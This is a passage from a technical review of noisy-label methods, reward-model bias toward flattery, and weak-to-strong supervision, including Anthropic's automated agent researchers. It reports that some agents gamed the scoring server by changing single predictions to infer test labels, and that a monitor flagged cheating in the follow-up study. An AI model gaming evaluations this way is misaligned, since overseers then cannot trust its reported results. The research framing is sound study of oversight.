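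Im and Li trained Llama models on sets of statements about an AI's attitudes, with some of the labels flipped at random. As more labels were flipped, accuracy began to fall sooner on topics where the model's representations were closer together, such as statements expressing a desire to remove safety precautions.

Im and Li expect the theorem to hold when flip rates differ between examples, with ε as the average. That assumption seems safe only if the flips are not concentrated on one kind of pair. If 5 percent of pairs involve flattery and annotators get 80 percent of those wrong, the average flip rate is only 4 percent, but the model will learn to reward flattery. They do expect larger errors when the wrong labels fall on the worst possible pairs.

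Nishimori and colleagues obtained a guarantee by changing the loss. They use losses for which the penalties for the two possible labels always add up to a constant C, like the ramp loss in PU learning. A flip then turns a loss of ℓ into C − ℓ, so if R is the risk with correct labels, the risk with a flip rate of ε is:

(1 − ε)R + ε(C − R) = (1 − 2ε)R + εC

As long as ε is below one half, the reward model that minimizes this also minimizes R. They extend the result to errors that are more common in one direction, and give the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model. But their noise model requires error rates below one half in both directions, and this annotator's error rate is 100% when the older model gives the better answer. If GPT-4's style is recognizable, a reward model can fit all of these labels by rewarding that style.

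### When annotators share a bias

Suppose many pairs contain a correct answer and a flattering wrong one. If annotators know which is correct but 40 percent of the labels flip at random, the Bradley-Terry model fits the data best when the correct answer scores log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher than the flattering one. The flips shrink the gap but leave the correct answer ahead. If instead 80 percent of annotators prefer the flattering answer, it scores 1.39 higher than the correct one. The wrong labels then have a loss of 0.22 and the correct labels a loss of 1.61, so small-loss selection discards the correct labels, as with the huskies.

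Annotators do have such biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes earlier findings that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that they also favor long answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows in theory how annotators' bias toward the user's stated opinion enters the reward model and how training then amplifies it. The paper conjectures that the effect is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers.

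The main tests of Collaborative Reward Modeling, SelectiveRM and CleanRM do not include a shared preference of this kind. Afsharrad and colleagues test "systematic shift" noise, but each shift moved a rating one step up or down with equal probability, so the shifts mostly cancelled out. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed at about 84 percent even when this noise affected every label.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) criticize tests that flip preferences at a fixed rate. Their method estimates a flip probability for each pair from the answers' lengths, how predictable the text is, and the gap between the two scores. It can represent annotators who make more mistakes on long answers, but not annotators who simply prefer the longer one, because these features don't depend on which answer the annotator picked. Fujisawa and colleagues' method finds flipped pairs by relying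 on a well-trained model to assign them a very low probability. A model that has learned to reward flattery would not do so for pairs that were flipped because of flattery.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) did add a systematic error, inserting flattering phrases into part of a preference dataset so that flattery became a strong but unreliable sign of a good answer. The standard reward model was generally the least accurate on natural examples, especially when much of the data contained such phrases. The other methods tested were designed to limit what a reward model learns from irrelevant features, so the experiment doesn't show how well peer review or optimal transport would have worked.

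Another remedy is to specify the direction of the bias in advance. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model compared answers using a written constitution that discourages flattery, but a reward model trained on its choices still learned to reward flattery. That reward model gives each behavior on a list its own weight, so the researchers could prohibit positive weights on undesirable behaviors. Penalizing flattery made the scores less sensitive to the user's stated opinion. This method doesn't require estimating how often the labels are wrong, but someone has to know about the bias and be able to recognize it in an answer.

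## Training strong models on weaker models' labels

A reward model that learns from people's mistaken preferences is one case of a strong model learning from a weaker supervisor. Burns and colleagues studied this broader problem in a 2023 experiment at OpenAI, using a small model as the teacher and PGR as the score. AI agents have since used the same setup to search for better training methods.

### The OpenAI experiment

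Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They tested three kinds of task:

- **Language questions.** They turned 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions with about as many of each answer.
- **Chess puzzles.** The model had to find the best move in a given position.
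- **Preferences.** The model had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, using data from the training of ChatGPT's reward models.

The teacher learned from the correct labels of half the training data and then labeled the other half for the student. For the language questions and preferences, its labels were probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance of "yes".

In plain fine-tuning, the student learns to predict the teacher's labels. Almost every student became more accurate than its teacher, but the margins varied widely.

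| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, up to about 0.4 or more when teacher and student were close in size | PGR falls |
| Preferences | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little improvement |

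Going up in small steps helped on chess. The teacher labeled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which then labeled puzzles for a still larger one, and so on. This did little for the language questions and nothing for preferences. Some chess students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. PGR doesn't show this, because it compares the student only with its teacher and the strong ceiling.

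The preference results matter most for oversight, because developers use reward models to train other systems. This task treats people's choices as the correct answers, and those choices contain errors. But random errors in the test labels can't explain the low PGR, because they shrink the student's gain and the whole gap by the same factor. Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the preferences, which raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. Stopping training when the student did best on correct labels brought it to between 0.3 and 0.4, but people overseeing a superhuman model would have no such labels.

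### Letting the student disagree

The largest improvement on the language questions came from a loss that rewards the student for trusting its own answers:

loss = (1 − α) × ℓ(student's prediction, teacher's label) + α × ℓ(student's prediction, student's own answer)

Here ℓ is the logarithmic loss, and the student's own answer is its prediction rounded to "yes" or "no". The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

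If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30 percent and the student gives it 90 percent, plain fine-tuning pulls the student toward 30 percent. With α at 0.75, the combined target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5 percent, so the student's prediction stays close to 90 percent.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for small students, which presumably have less knowledge worth trusting, and it didn't help on every dataset.

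The rounding also depends on a class prior, the assumed share of "yes" answers. Burns and colleagues set the cut-off so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", which was right because they had balanced the datasets. For unbalanced tasks, they suggest taking the share from the teacher's predictions. If 1 percent of programs contained sabotage but the teacher flagged 5 percent, the loss would push the student to flag 5 percent too.

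### What the noisy-label methods added

Burns and colleagues list bootstrapping, noise-robust losses and noise modeling as common approaches to noisy labels. The confidence loss is a form of bootstrapping because it replaces part of each label with the network's own prediction.

The other methods they tried helped less. A noise-robust loss called generalized cross-entropy was no better than the ordinary one. They also tried keeping only the 5 to 20 percent of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the teacher's labels were about 60 percent accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70 to 80 percent. These preliminary tests were not carefully tuned and did not include co-teaching or a transition matrix, so they provide little evidence about most of the methods from RIKEN's circle.

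### Do students copy their teachers' mistakes?

With unlimited data, a flexible enough student trained only to predict the teacher's labels would reproduce all of them, including the wrong ones, so its PGR would be zero. Real students train briefly on limited data, but Burns and colleagues still found signs of copying.

When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data. It was learning patterns in the teacher's mistakes. It could not have been memorizing individual examples, as the image networks in the co-teaching experiments did, because it had not yet seen any example twice.

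On the language questions, stopping training when the student scored best on correct labels gave a PGR 0.15 higher than training to the end. Stopping when it scored best on the teacher's labels gave only about a third of that gain. Noisy validation labels work well when the errors are random, but a student that copies its teacher's mistakes scores well on labels that contain the same mistakes.

Burns and colleagues also found that students often agreed with their teachers at a rate above the teachers' accuracy. If a teacher is right 70 percent of the time and the student agrees with it 85 percent of the time, both must give the same wrong answer to at least 15 percent of the questions. The confidence loss reduced this agreement, mainly by making students copy fewer mistakes.

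Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting smaller models' errors when data are limited.

They then varied the kind of error while keeping the error rate the same. In one test, the teacher and student were both simple classifiers that used features from the same language model, but the teacher had only some of the features. The student could reproduce every mistake the teacher made, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the teacher. When they replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

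A more extreme test added the teacher's label to each question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student then only had to repeat the label. The average PGR was 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original questions.

This is a serious problem for the analogy with human supervisors, because language models learn from a huge amount of human writing. A future model may therefore predict a human's mistaken judgment far more easily than GPT-4 could predict a small model's. Burns and colleagues say this may make their results too optimistic. Researchers disagree about how systematic human errors are.

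### How a student can surpass its teacher

Burns and colleagues tested how weak labels bring out what a student learned in pretraining. They used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the student's internal features. The classifier was 72 percent accurate with the original features and 78 percent accurate after the student had trained on the teacher's labels. Fine-tuning the whole student on correct labels gave 82 percent. Training on the weak labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the student's features, even though many of those labels were wrong.

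The knowledge need not come from seeing human answers during pretraining. In another test, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was 56.6 percent accurate. The student used features from DINO, a model that had learned from images without labels, and reached 64.2 percent against a ceiling of 74.9 percent, for a PGR of 0.42.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask when this kind of improvement must happen. They distinguish "pseudolabel correction", where the student correctly labels examples the teacher got wrong, from "coverage expansion", where the student does well on examples the teacher didn't label.

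Their example is a crude teacher for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise leaves it unlabeled. A student that only counts words could reproduce these rules exactly and learn nothing else. A student with features from a pretrained language model represents "incredible, I want my money back" as similar to other complaints, many of them correctly labeled.

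For the student to correct the teacher's mistakes, wrongly labeled reviews must therefore have enough correctly labeled neighbors, such as paraphrases, and the student must usually give neighbors the same label. Copying the mistakes would then make the student get many correctly labeled reviews wrong too, which would increase its training loss.

Lang and colleagues measure the first condition with a number c. For any large enough group of correctly labeled reviews that a possible student gets right, they calculate its share of all the correctly labeled reviews. They then find the share of wrongly labeled reviews that have a neighbor in the group. The second share must always be more than c times the first. If the student treats all neighbors alike and its disagreement with the teacher isn't too large, then within each true class:

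student's error ≤ D + ε(1 − 1.5c)

where D is how often the student disagrees with the teacher, and ε is the teacher's error rate. A student that treats some neighbors differently has a higher bound.

The table shows the results for reviews that the teacher labeled. All values except c are percentages. The student's figures come from the worst of five runs, and the bound comes from a tighter version of the formula.

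| True class | Teacher's error | Student's disagreement | c | Upper bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11 | 12 | 0.85 | 5 | 4 |
| Positive | 33 | 29 | 0.50 | 37 | 35 |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but was slightly worse than the teacher on positive ones, where c was lower.

Coverage expansion requires unlabeled reviews to resemble labeled ones and to have correctly and incorrectly labeled neighbors in roughly the usual proportions. The student's error rate was 16 percent on unlabeled negative reviews and 29 percent on unlabeled positive ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

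The huskies in the forest photographs fail the first condition. If volunteers label every husky "wolf", a husky's closest neighbors are other huskies with the same wrong label. Lang and colleagues' test can detect this problem, but it needs correct labels to identify the teacher's mistakes.

They also argue that the usual theories of label noise don't fit a weak teacher. A fixed model that mislabels a review will mislabel it the same way every time, so no random process is corrupting the labels. This rules out class-conditional noise, which most transition-matrix methods assume. They doubt that even instance-dependent noise describes the errors well, since each example's error probability is exactly zero or one.

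### Learning a hard clue from an easy one

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) follows the training of a specific network to explain how it can learn something its teacher can't. Suppose the teacher recognizes animals by their faces but not their tails. It can still correctly label photographs that show both. A stronger student can learn from these photographs what each animal's tail looks like, then identify an animal when only its tail is visible.

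In the model, each example contains two clues and some irrelevant noise. The clues may both be easy, both be hard, or be one of each. The teacher is a linear network, which can't learn the hard clues, so it is right only half the time when both clues are hard. The student is a two-layer network that can learn both kinds.

The student needs enough examples with both kinds of clue. Let p be the share of training examples that contain both. In one version of the theory, where noise dominates learning, the number of training examples required is proportional to 1/p², so halving p quadruples the data needed.

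Oh and colleagues ran a simulation in which 40 percent of examples had only easy clues, 30 percent had only hard clues and 30 percent had both. The teacher was 85.1 percent accurate. The results depended on the number of examples it labeled for the student:

- With 75 examples, the student memorized the labels and did about as well as the teacher on new data.
- With 2,000, it surpassed the teacher even after fitting all the training labels.
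- With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training, then got worse as training continued.

The decline with 20,000 examples is surprising, since more data usually helps. Oh and colleagues suggest that once the student has fitted the correct labels, most of the remaining loss comes from the wrong ones, which then dominate training, so the student starts to forget the hard clues. They proved that good results occur early, but not that the decline must follow.

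The gains were smaller on handwritten digits, where Oh and colleagues paired bright and dim images and added noise around them. The student's accuracy was 84.6 percent with 500 examples, 88.5 with 1,500 and 86.6 with 2,500, while the teachers averaged about 86. The student's accuracy varied by up to 4 points between runs, so the peak at 1,500 examples is only suggestive.

The teacher's errors in the theory are also convenient, because they don't consistently point to one wrong answer. When the teacher sees only hard clues, its answer depends on irrelevant noise. A human overseer who always misreads the same hard clue would be a worse teacher.

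### A theory from RIKEN

Taiji Suzuki works on deep learning theory at the University of Tokyo and RIKEN AIP. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Ryoya Awano and Suzuki study a strong reward model that learns from a small model specialized in one skill, such as judging whether an answer is polite.

They represent each prompt and answer as a list x of d numbers. The true reward is a sum of parts, one for each of K skills:

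r(x) = r₁(θ₁ · x) + r₂(θ₂ · x) + … + r_K(θ_K · x)

Each θ is a direction in the space of possible answers, and each part of the reward depends only on how far the answer lies along one of these directions. To judge politeness, for example, the strong model has to find the politeness direction.

The main assumption is that, for each skill, pretraining has narrowed the strong model's search from d dimensions to a subspace of s dimensions that contains the correct direction. When the skill is politeness, the strong model generates answers that lie almost entirely in the politeness subspace, and the small model scores them. Training on a transformed version of these scores turns the strong model's politeness neurons toward that direction.

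Awano and Suzuki prove that the number of scored answers needed grows as s^(3/2), apart from logarithmic factors, and that the full dimension d matters only in those factors. In their simulation, d is 1,024 and s is 128, so s^(3/2) is about 1,450. In a 10,000-step run, the politeness neurons with a suitable starting point reached an alignment of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

They compare this with standard fine-tuning, which uses correct scores on answers drawn from all d dimensions. In the simulation, standard fine-tuning hadn't finished after 20 million examples, and theory predicts that it would need about 100 million. The advantage over standard fine-tuning comes from the choice of answers and the transformation of the scores. A perfect teacher could use both, so the result doesn't mean that a weak teacher is better than a correct one.

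The student also keeps its other skills if they have more neurons than the skill it is learning or contribute less to the reward. In the simulation, neurons for a second, related skill stayed almost perfectly aligned with their own direction. Under standard fine-tuning, their alignment with the first skill's direction rose to about 0.8, and they lost much of their original function.

The theorem does not guarantee that the student's alignment error will fall below the largest of three quantities: the teacher's prediction error, the error in the teacher's direction, and the share of the student's answers that lie outside the right subspace. It also requires all three to start small, at most about 1/√s.

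Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses its teacher, a politeness specialist, because it learns politeness while keeping skills the teacher never had. But performance gap recovered (PGR) measures only performance on the teacher's own task, so a student that matched the teacher on politeness and kept every other skill would score zero. The theory therefore explains how a good but narrow supervisor could direct a broad model, but it doesn't show whether the model can correct a supervisor who is often wrong.

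The result on other skills is also incomplete, because it covers the directions that neurons detect but not the weights that turn them into a final reward. Awano and Suzuki point out that the usual way of training those weights would push the ones for other skills toward zero, because the specialist's scores contain no information about those skills. They suggest that penalizing changes to the weights might prevent this.

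### When refining the labels isn't enough

Some methods have the strong model improve the teacher's labels before training on them. For example, the strong model might see several of the teacher's answers in its prompt and then write new ones. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach can leave an error that no amount of data removes.

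They assume that a language model's answers are a mixture produced by several hidden "concepts". Suppose a strong model sometimes answers as a careful teacher and sometimes as a salesman, and the developers want only the teacher. A weak model answers like the teacher but gets more facts wrong. Training the strong model directly on the weak model's answers passes on those errors. With refinement, the strong model uses its own knowledge but must infer the desired manner from the weak model's examples.

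If it infers the manner correctly 90 percent of the time, 10 percent of the refined answers still sound like a salesman. Refining more questions produces more answers with the same mixture. In general, the share of refined answers that come from concept k is:

q̂(k) = Σⱼ q(j) P(k | j)

where q(j) is the desired share of concept j, and P(k | j) is the probability that the model infers k when the examples show j. This is a transition matrix for concepts instead of labels. Giving the model clearer examples can reduce the confusion, but it usually won't eliminate it.

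Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealized procedure that does converge to the right answer. It estimates the concepts in both models' outputs, matches them, then combines the strong model's version of each concept in the proportions found in the weak model's outputs. For one simplified model of language, the proof requires "anchor words", each of which only one hidden state can produce. These words serve much the same purpose as anchor points in estimating a transition matrix. Somerstep and colleagues say the full procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

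They tested a simple version by teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona from the answers of smaller models. Training it directly on those answers made it less accurate, and refinement kept its accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona. Grouping GPT-4o-mini's own answers and training it on the group closest to the smaller models' answers kept its accuracy and transferred the persona. However, a persona is unusually easy to spot in a text, and a concept such as honesty may not form such a clear group.

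These results don't contradict those of Lang and colleagues, whose film-review student improves because it can't easily fit the teacher's mistakes. Somerstep and colleagues instead assume a teacher with a consistent bias that the student can fit.

### Transferring what training changed

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a small model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. They then compare its probabilities before and after this training, and use the change, rather than the small model's answers, to train a larger model.

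The score for an answer y to a question x is:

Δ(y | x) = log π_after(y | x) − log π_before(y | x)

The difference is positive if training made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. Under standard assumptions about reinforcement learning, it equals the reward used to train the small model, up to a scale factor and a constant for each question.

Suppose training raises the small model's probability of using a certain proof technique from 10 to 20 percent, and a larger model already uses it 40 percent of the time. Imitating the small model would push the larger one down toward 20 percent. The new method instead multiplies the larger model's weight on that technique by 20/10 and its weight on the alternatives by 80/90. At the simplest setting, this raises the larger model's probability from 40 to 60 percent.

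The larger model writes its own solutions, and the two versions of the small model score the likely next words at each step. A penalty keeps the larger model from moving too far from its starting point.

The table shows percent accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 28.5 to 51.3 percent on the 2024 problems and from 24.0 to 37.5 percent on the 2025 problems.

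| Student | 2024, before | 2024, after | 2025, before | 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B improved even though they were already better than the trained small model. When R1-Distill-7B imitated the small model's answers instead, its accuracy on the 2024 problems fell from 56.7 percent to about 50 percent.

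The method also saves computing time. In a separate comparison, Feng and colleagues ran 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 processors, which took about 160 hours for a small model and 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter one. Transferring the small model's improvement to the larger model took about 4 more hours on 8 processors and gave a better result than training the larger model directly for the same number of steps.

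The scores are reliable only where the small model's change is relevant to the student. Training on longer solutions made one student less accurate, possibly because the later steps were too different from what the small model would write. The best penalty strength also differed between pairs of models.

The method trains the weak model first because that takes less compute than training the stronger one. The weak model learned from problems whose answers a computer could check, so its supervision wasn't weak in the sense of the OpenAI experiment. If people instead rewarded it for answers that merely looked right, training would shift its probabilities toward such answers, and the method would pass that shift on to the stronger model.

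## AI agents searching for better weak-to-strong methods

In April 2026, Anthropic reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) that nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had closed almost the whole gap between a weakly supervised model and one trained on clean labels. Each agent was a language model that wrote code, ran experiments and decided what to try next without a person directing each step. The agents looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels, and several of the methods they found resemble older ways of handling noisy labels.

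### The search

The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The task was to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. In OpenAI's 2023 experiment, plain fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap on this kind of task. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which are sets of rated answers. The test used other examples from the same sets, plus comparisons from two separate benchmarks.

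To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

- training on all the teacher's labels
- training only on the labels the teacher was confident about
- drawing out the student's own judgments without any labels
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge

The best PGR they reached was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

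Each agent had its own workspace, shared a forum and code store with the others, and could submit predictions to a server that returned their PGR. Each also started with a vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their best score was just under three times the human one. Giving the agents a fixed workflow also made their results worse.

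The comparison with the humans is uneven because the agents worked far more hours and could submit predictions without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions in effect made the test set a validation set, so the 0.97 is the best of many attempts at the same questions. Some agents also gamed the scoring, for instance by changing single predictions to work out the test labels, which is why results on held-out data matter.

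The larger problem for oversight is that the agents chose which training methods to keep based on the server's scores, which relied on clean labels, even though the students trained on weak ones.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods in detail, but not the one that scored 0.97. They do not compare the methods with research on noisy labels, so the last column of this table is an interpretation based on their pseudocode.

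| Method | PGR | Closest idea in noisy-label research |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution | 0.93 | Bootstrapping, which mixes in the network's own predictions |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | A transition matrix for each example |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Small-loss selection |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Training on easy examples first |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Judging a label by how the network learns it |

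### Modeling the teacher's errors

The method that scored 0.78 estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each pair of answers, then corrects the label accordingly.

The method first has the student, before any fine-tuning, compare answers A and B under three wordings of the question, with the answers in both orders. The average of these six judgments gives a prior probability that A is better, and their spread measures how much they vary with wording and order. The method then estimates two rates for each pair of answers: how often the teacher would pick A if A were better, and how often it would pick A if B were better. Both rates depend on the teacher's confidence, the average and spread of the student's judgments, and whether the two models agree. The method chooses the rates that make the teacher's labels most probable.

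Bayes' rule combines the rates with the prior. Suppose the student gives A a prior of 0.7, and the teacher, which is right 65 percent of the time on such pairs, picks B. The probability that A is better is then:

(0.7 × 0.35) / (0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.65) = 0.245 / 0.44 ≈ 0.56

The student therefore trains on a label that slightly favors A, although the teacher chose B. If the teacher were right 90 percent of the time on such pairs, the result would be 0.21, which strongly favors B. If it were right only half the time, its label would carry no information and the result would stay at 0.7.

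After training on the corrected labels, the student makes better predictions, which the method uses to re-estimate the teacher's error rates and correct the labels again. It then repeats the cycle once more. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximization, or EM.

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) traces this approach, fitting noise models by EM, back to 2012 work by Mnih and Hinton on two-class labels. It also notes that many such methods are closely related to forward correction. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Noise Modeling Network* (2020) used EM with errors that depend on both the input and the true label. The agents' method fits its error rates by maximizing the same sum that appears in the forward loss, but with a separate transition matrix for each pair.

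The closest method from RIKEN is probably the one that Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, proposed with Niu and Sugiyama. They assume that every label comes with a score r, the probability that it is correct. For a photograph labeled "wolf", the chance that volunteers would correctly record such a wolf is then:

r × (probability of the recorded label "wolf") / (probability that it is a wolf)

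With r at 0.9, a 0.5 chance that a volunteer would say "wolf", and a 0.6 chance that the photograph shows one, this comes to 0.9 × 0.5/0.6, or 0.75. A network trained on the noisy labels estimates the 0.5. The classifier being trained supplies the 0.6 and updates it after each pass through the data. Berthon and colleagues also need anchor points, and they assume that the example affects how likely an error is but not which wrong class the label names. The second assumption always holds when there are only two classes, because only one class can be wrong.

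They assume the confidence scores are accurate, whereas the agents' method learns how the teacher's confidence relates to its errors. But the method has no clean labels to learn this from, so it uses the student's predictions as evidence. This can distinguish unclear examples from careless labelers only if those predictions are reasonably accurate. When both models make the same mistake, the correction reinforces it. For example, if the student assigns a prior of 0.7 to a flattering wrong answer and the teacher also picks that answer, the corrected label assigns it 0.81.

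### Selecting, ordering and softening labels

The next three methods look for signs that a label is reliable, then drop, postpone or weaken the others.

Wen and colleagues single out overlap density, which scored 0.75, as an "alien" idea. At least the name came from human researchers. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) used it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* for the share of examples that contain both an easy clue and a hard one, like the photographs that show both an animal's face and its tail. To find these examples, they set aside those on which the teacher is unsure, assuming that these contain only hard clues, and then look for the remaining examples that most resemble them.

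The agents' method does something else under the same name. It scores each example on four questions:

1. Can a simple classifier, trained on the student's features for other examples, predict the teacher's label?
2. Do the most similar examples have the same label?
3. Are there many similar examples?
4. Is the teacher fairly confident without being certain, ideally at about 89 percent?

The student then trains only on the better-scoring half, with the two classes kept in balance. Like small-loss selection, this keeps the labels that fit a pattern, so a mistake the teacher makes regularly could score well on all four measures.

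Similar filters had failed in *weak to strong*, an earlier study by the research group EleutherAI. It used a teacher of the same size and model family as the agents' teacher, with Llama 3 8B as the student. Removing the 10 percent of labels that disagreed most with a simple classifier or with neighboring examples gave worse results than plain training across 21 language datasets. The agents dropped five times as much data, combined more signals and worked on a different task, any of which could explain their better result. They could also keep adjusting the filter until the test score rose.

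Filtering has another drawback when some examples are more likely to be mislabeled than others. Berthon and colleagues simulated three classes arranged in rings, with more label errors toward the top. Small-loss selection came to pick mostly examples from the cleaner bottom, so the network trained on data unlike the data it would later be used on. A weak teacher's errors are likely to be concentrated in the hard questions, where a stronger student is most needed.

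The MDL curriculum, which scored 0.68, discards no data. MDL stands for minimum description length, the idea that real patterns allow data to be compressed. The student first makes two passes through the half of the data on which the teacher is most confident. It then makes three passes through all the data at half the learning rate, so that it keeps most of what it learned first. Co-teaching starts with all the data and narrows it later, because the network's losses become informative only after some training, whereas the teacher's confidence is available from the start.

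Epiplexity, at 0.62, takes its name from *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which defines it as the structure in data that an observer with limited computing power can learn, as opposed to random noise. The agents measured something much simpler. They split the data in two, trained a model on each half and had it relabel the other half. They then trained on the new labels and recorded how far the loss on each example fell. They kept the labels of the 60 percent of examples whose loss fell most and moved the other labels toward 50 percent, most strongly where the loss fell least.

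How far the loss falls is a rougher signal than a small loss. An example that the model gets right from the beginning can look like noise because its loss has little room to fall, while a wrong label can look like structure if the model eventually memorizes it and the loss drops sharply. The lower score is consistent with this explanation, but nobody tested it.

### Relying on the student's own consistency

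The method that reached 0.93 relies much less on the teacher. It starts with contrast-consistent search, an existing technique that searches a model's internal activations for a direction separating true statements from false ones, using only the requirement that the answers be consistent. Here, consistency means that if A is better than B when A comes first, A should still be better when B comes first. The search doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the teacher's labels.

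Where the search and the teacher agree, the example appears often in training. Where they disagree, it rarely appears. After one pass through this data, the method stops using labels altogether. It makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves toward those that improve a score:

consistency × confidence = (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

Here p is the probability the student gives to A being better when A comes first, and q is the probability it gives to B being better when B comes first. A student with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 scores 1 × 0.8, or 0.8. A student that favors whichever answer comes first, with p and q both 0.9, scores 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The final prediction combines 16 students trained from different random starting points.

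This score rewards consistency and confidence but not correctness, so a student that always confidently prefers the longer answer gets full marks. The method worked because consistency apparently led this student toward judgments that matched people's preferences, and because the teacher was right often enough to point it in the right direction.

Wen and colleagues remark that modeling the probability that a label is correct may sound elegant and still do worse than simple self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. But the scores are too limited to show that drawing out what the student knows works better than repairing the labels. They come from one dataset and one pair of models, and different agents may have put different amounts of work into each idea. When the researchers tuned label-free methods by hand, they did not get near 0.93 either.

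### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

To see whether the methods worked elsewhere, Wen and colleagues applied the two highest-scoring ones to checking solutions to mathematics problems and checking computer code. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. Anthropic gives these scores:

| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
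| Second best | Not stated | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best method scored 0.47 on code, still about double the human baseline. The other method depends heavily on the judgments the student makes before training, and Wen and colleagues say it failed on code because the student was much worse at judging code than mathematics.

They also tried the noise-model method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and comparisons of how helpful chat answers were. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this method the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it scored 0.78. Neither document reports a production trial of the method that scored 0.97.

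Wen and colleagues explain that the base model's preferences between the two answers were too weak to correct many labels. When the teacher is right 65 percent of the time, the student overturns a label only if its prior for the other answer is above 0.65. In the earlier example, a prior of 0.52 for A gives a corrected probability of 0.37, so the teacher's choice of B stands. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, since they only had it answer "A" or "B" in a single step. Letting it reason first might have produced stronger preferences, but they had not tried that.

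### Follow-up work

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the April result. The main follow-up, which shares two of its authors, addresses a different problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery, in small open models. Another version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

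The new study guarded better against overfitting by testing methods on benchmarks the agents never saw, one for each of ten behaviors. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly agents rerunning the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance. The best method beat every proposal from 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

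In one test that resembled weak-to-strong training, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This raised the early version's score on an automated behavior audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The agents were optimizing for that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence of generalization than the results on the hidden benchmarks.

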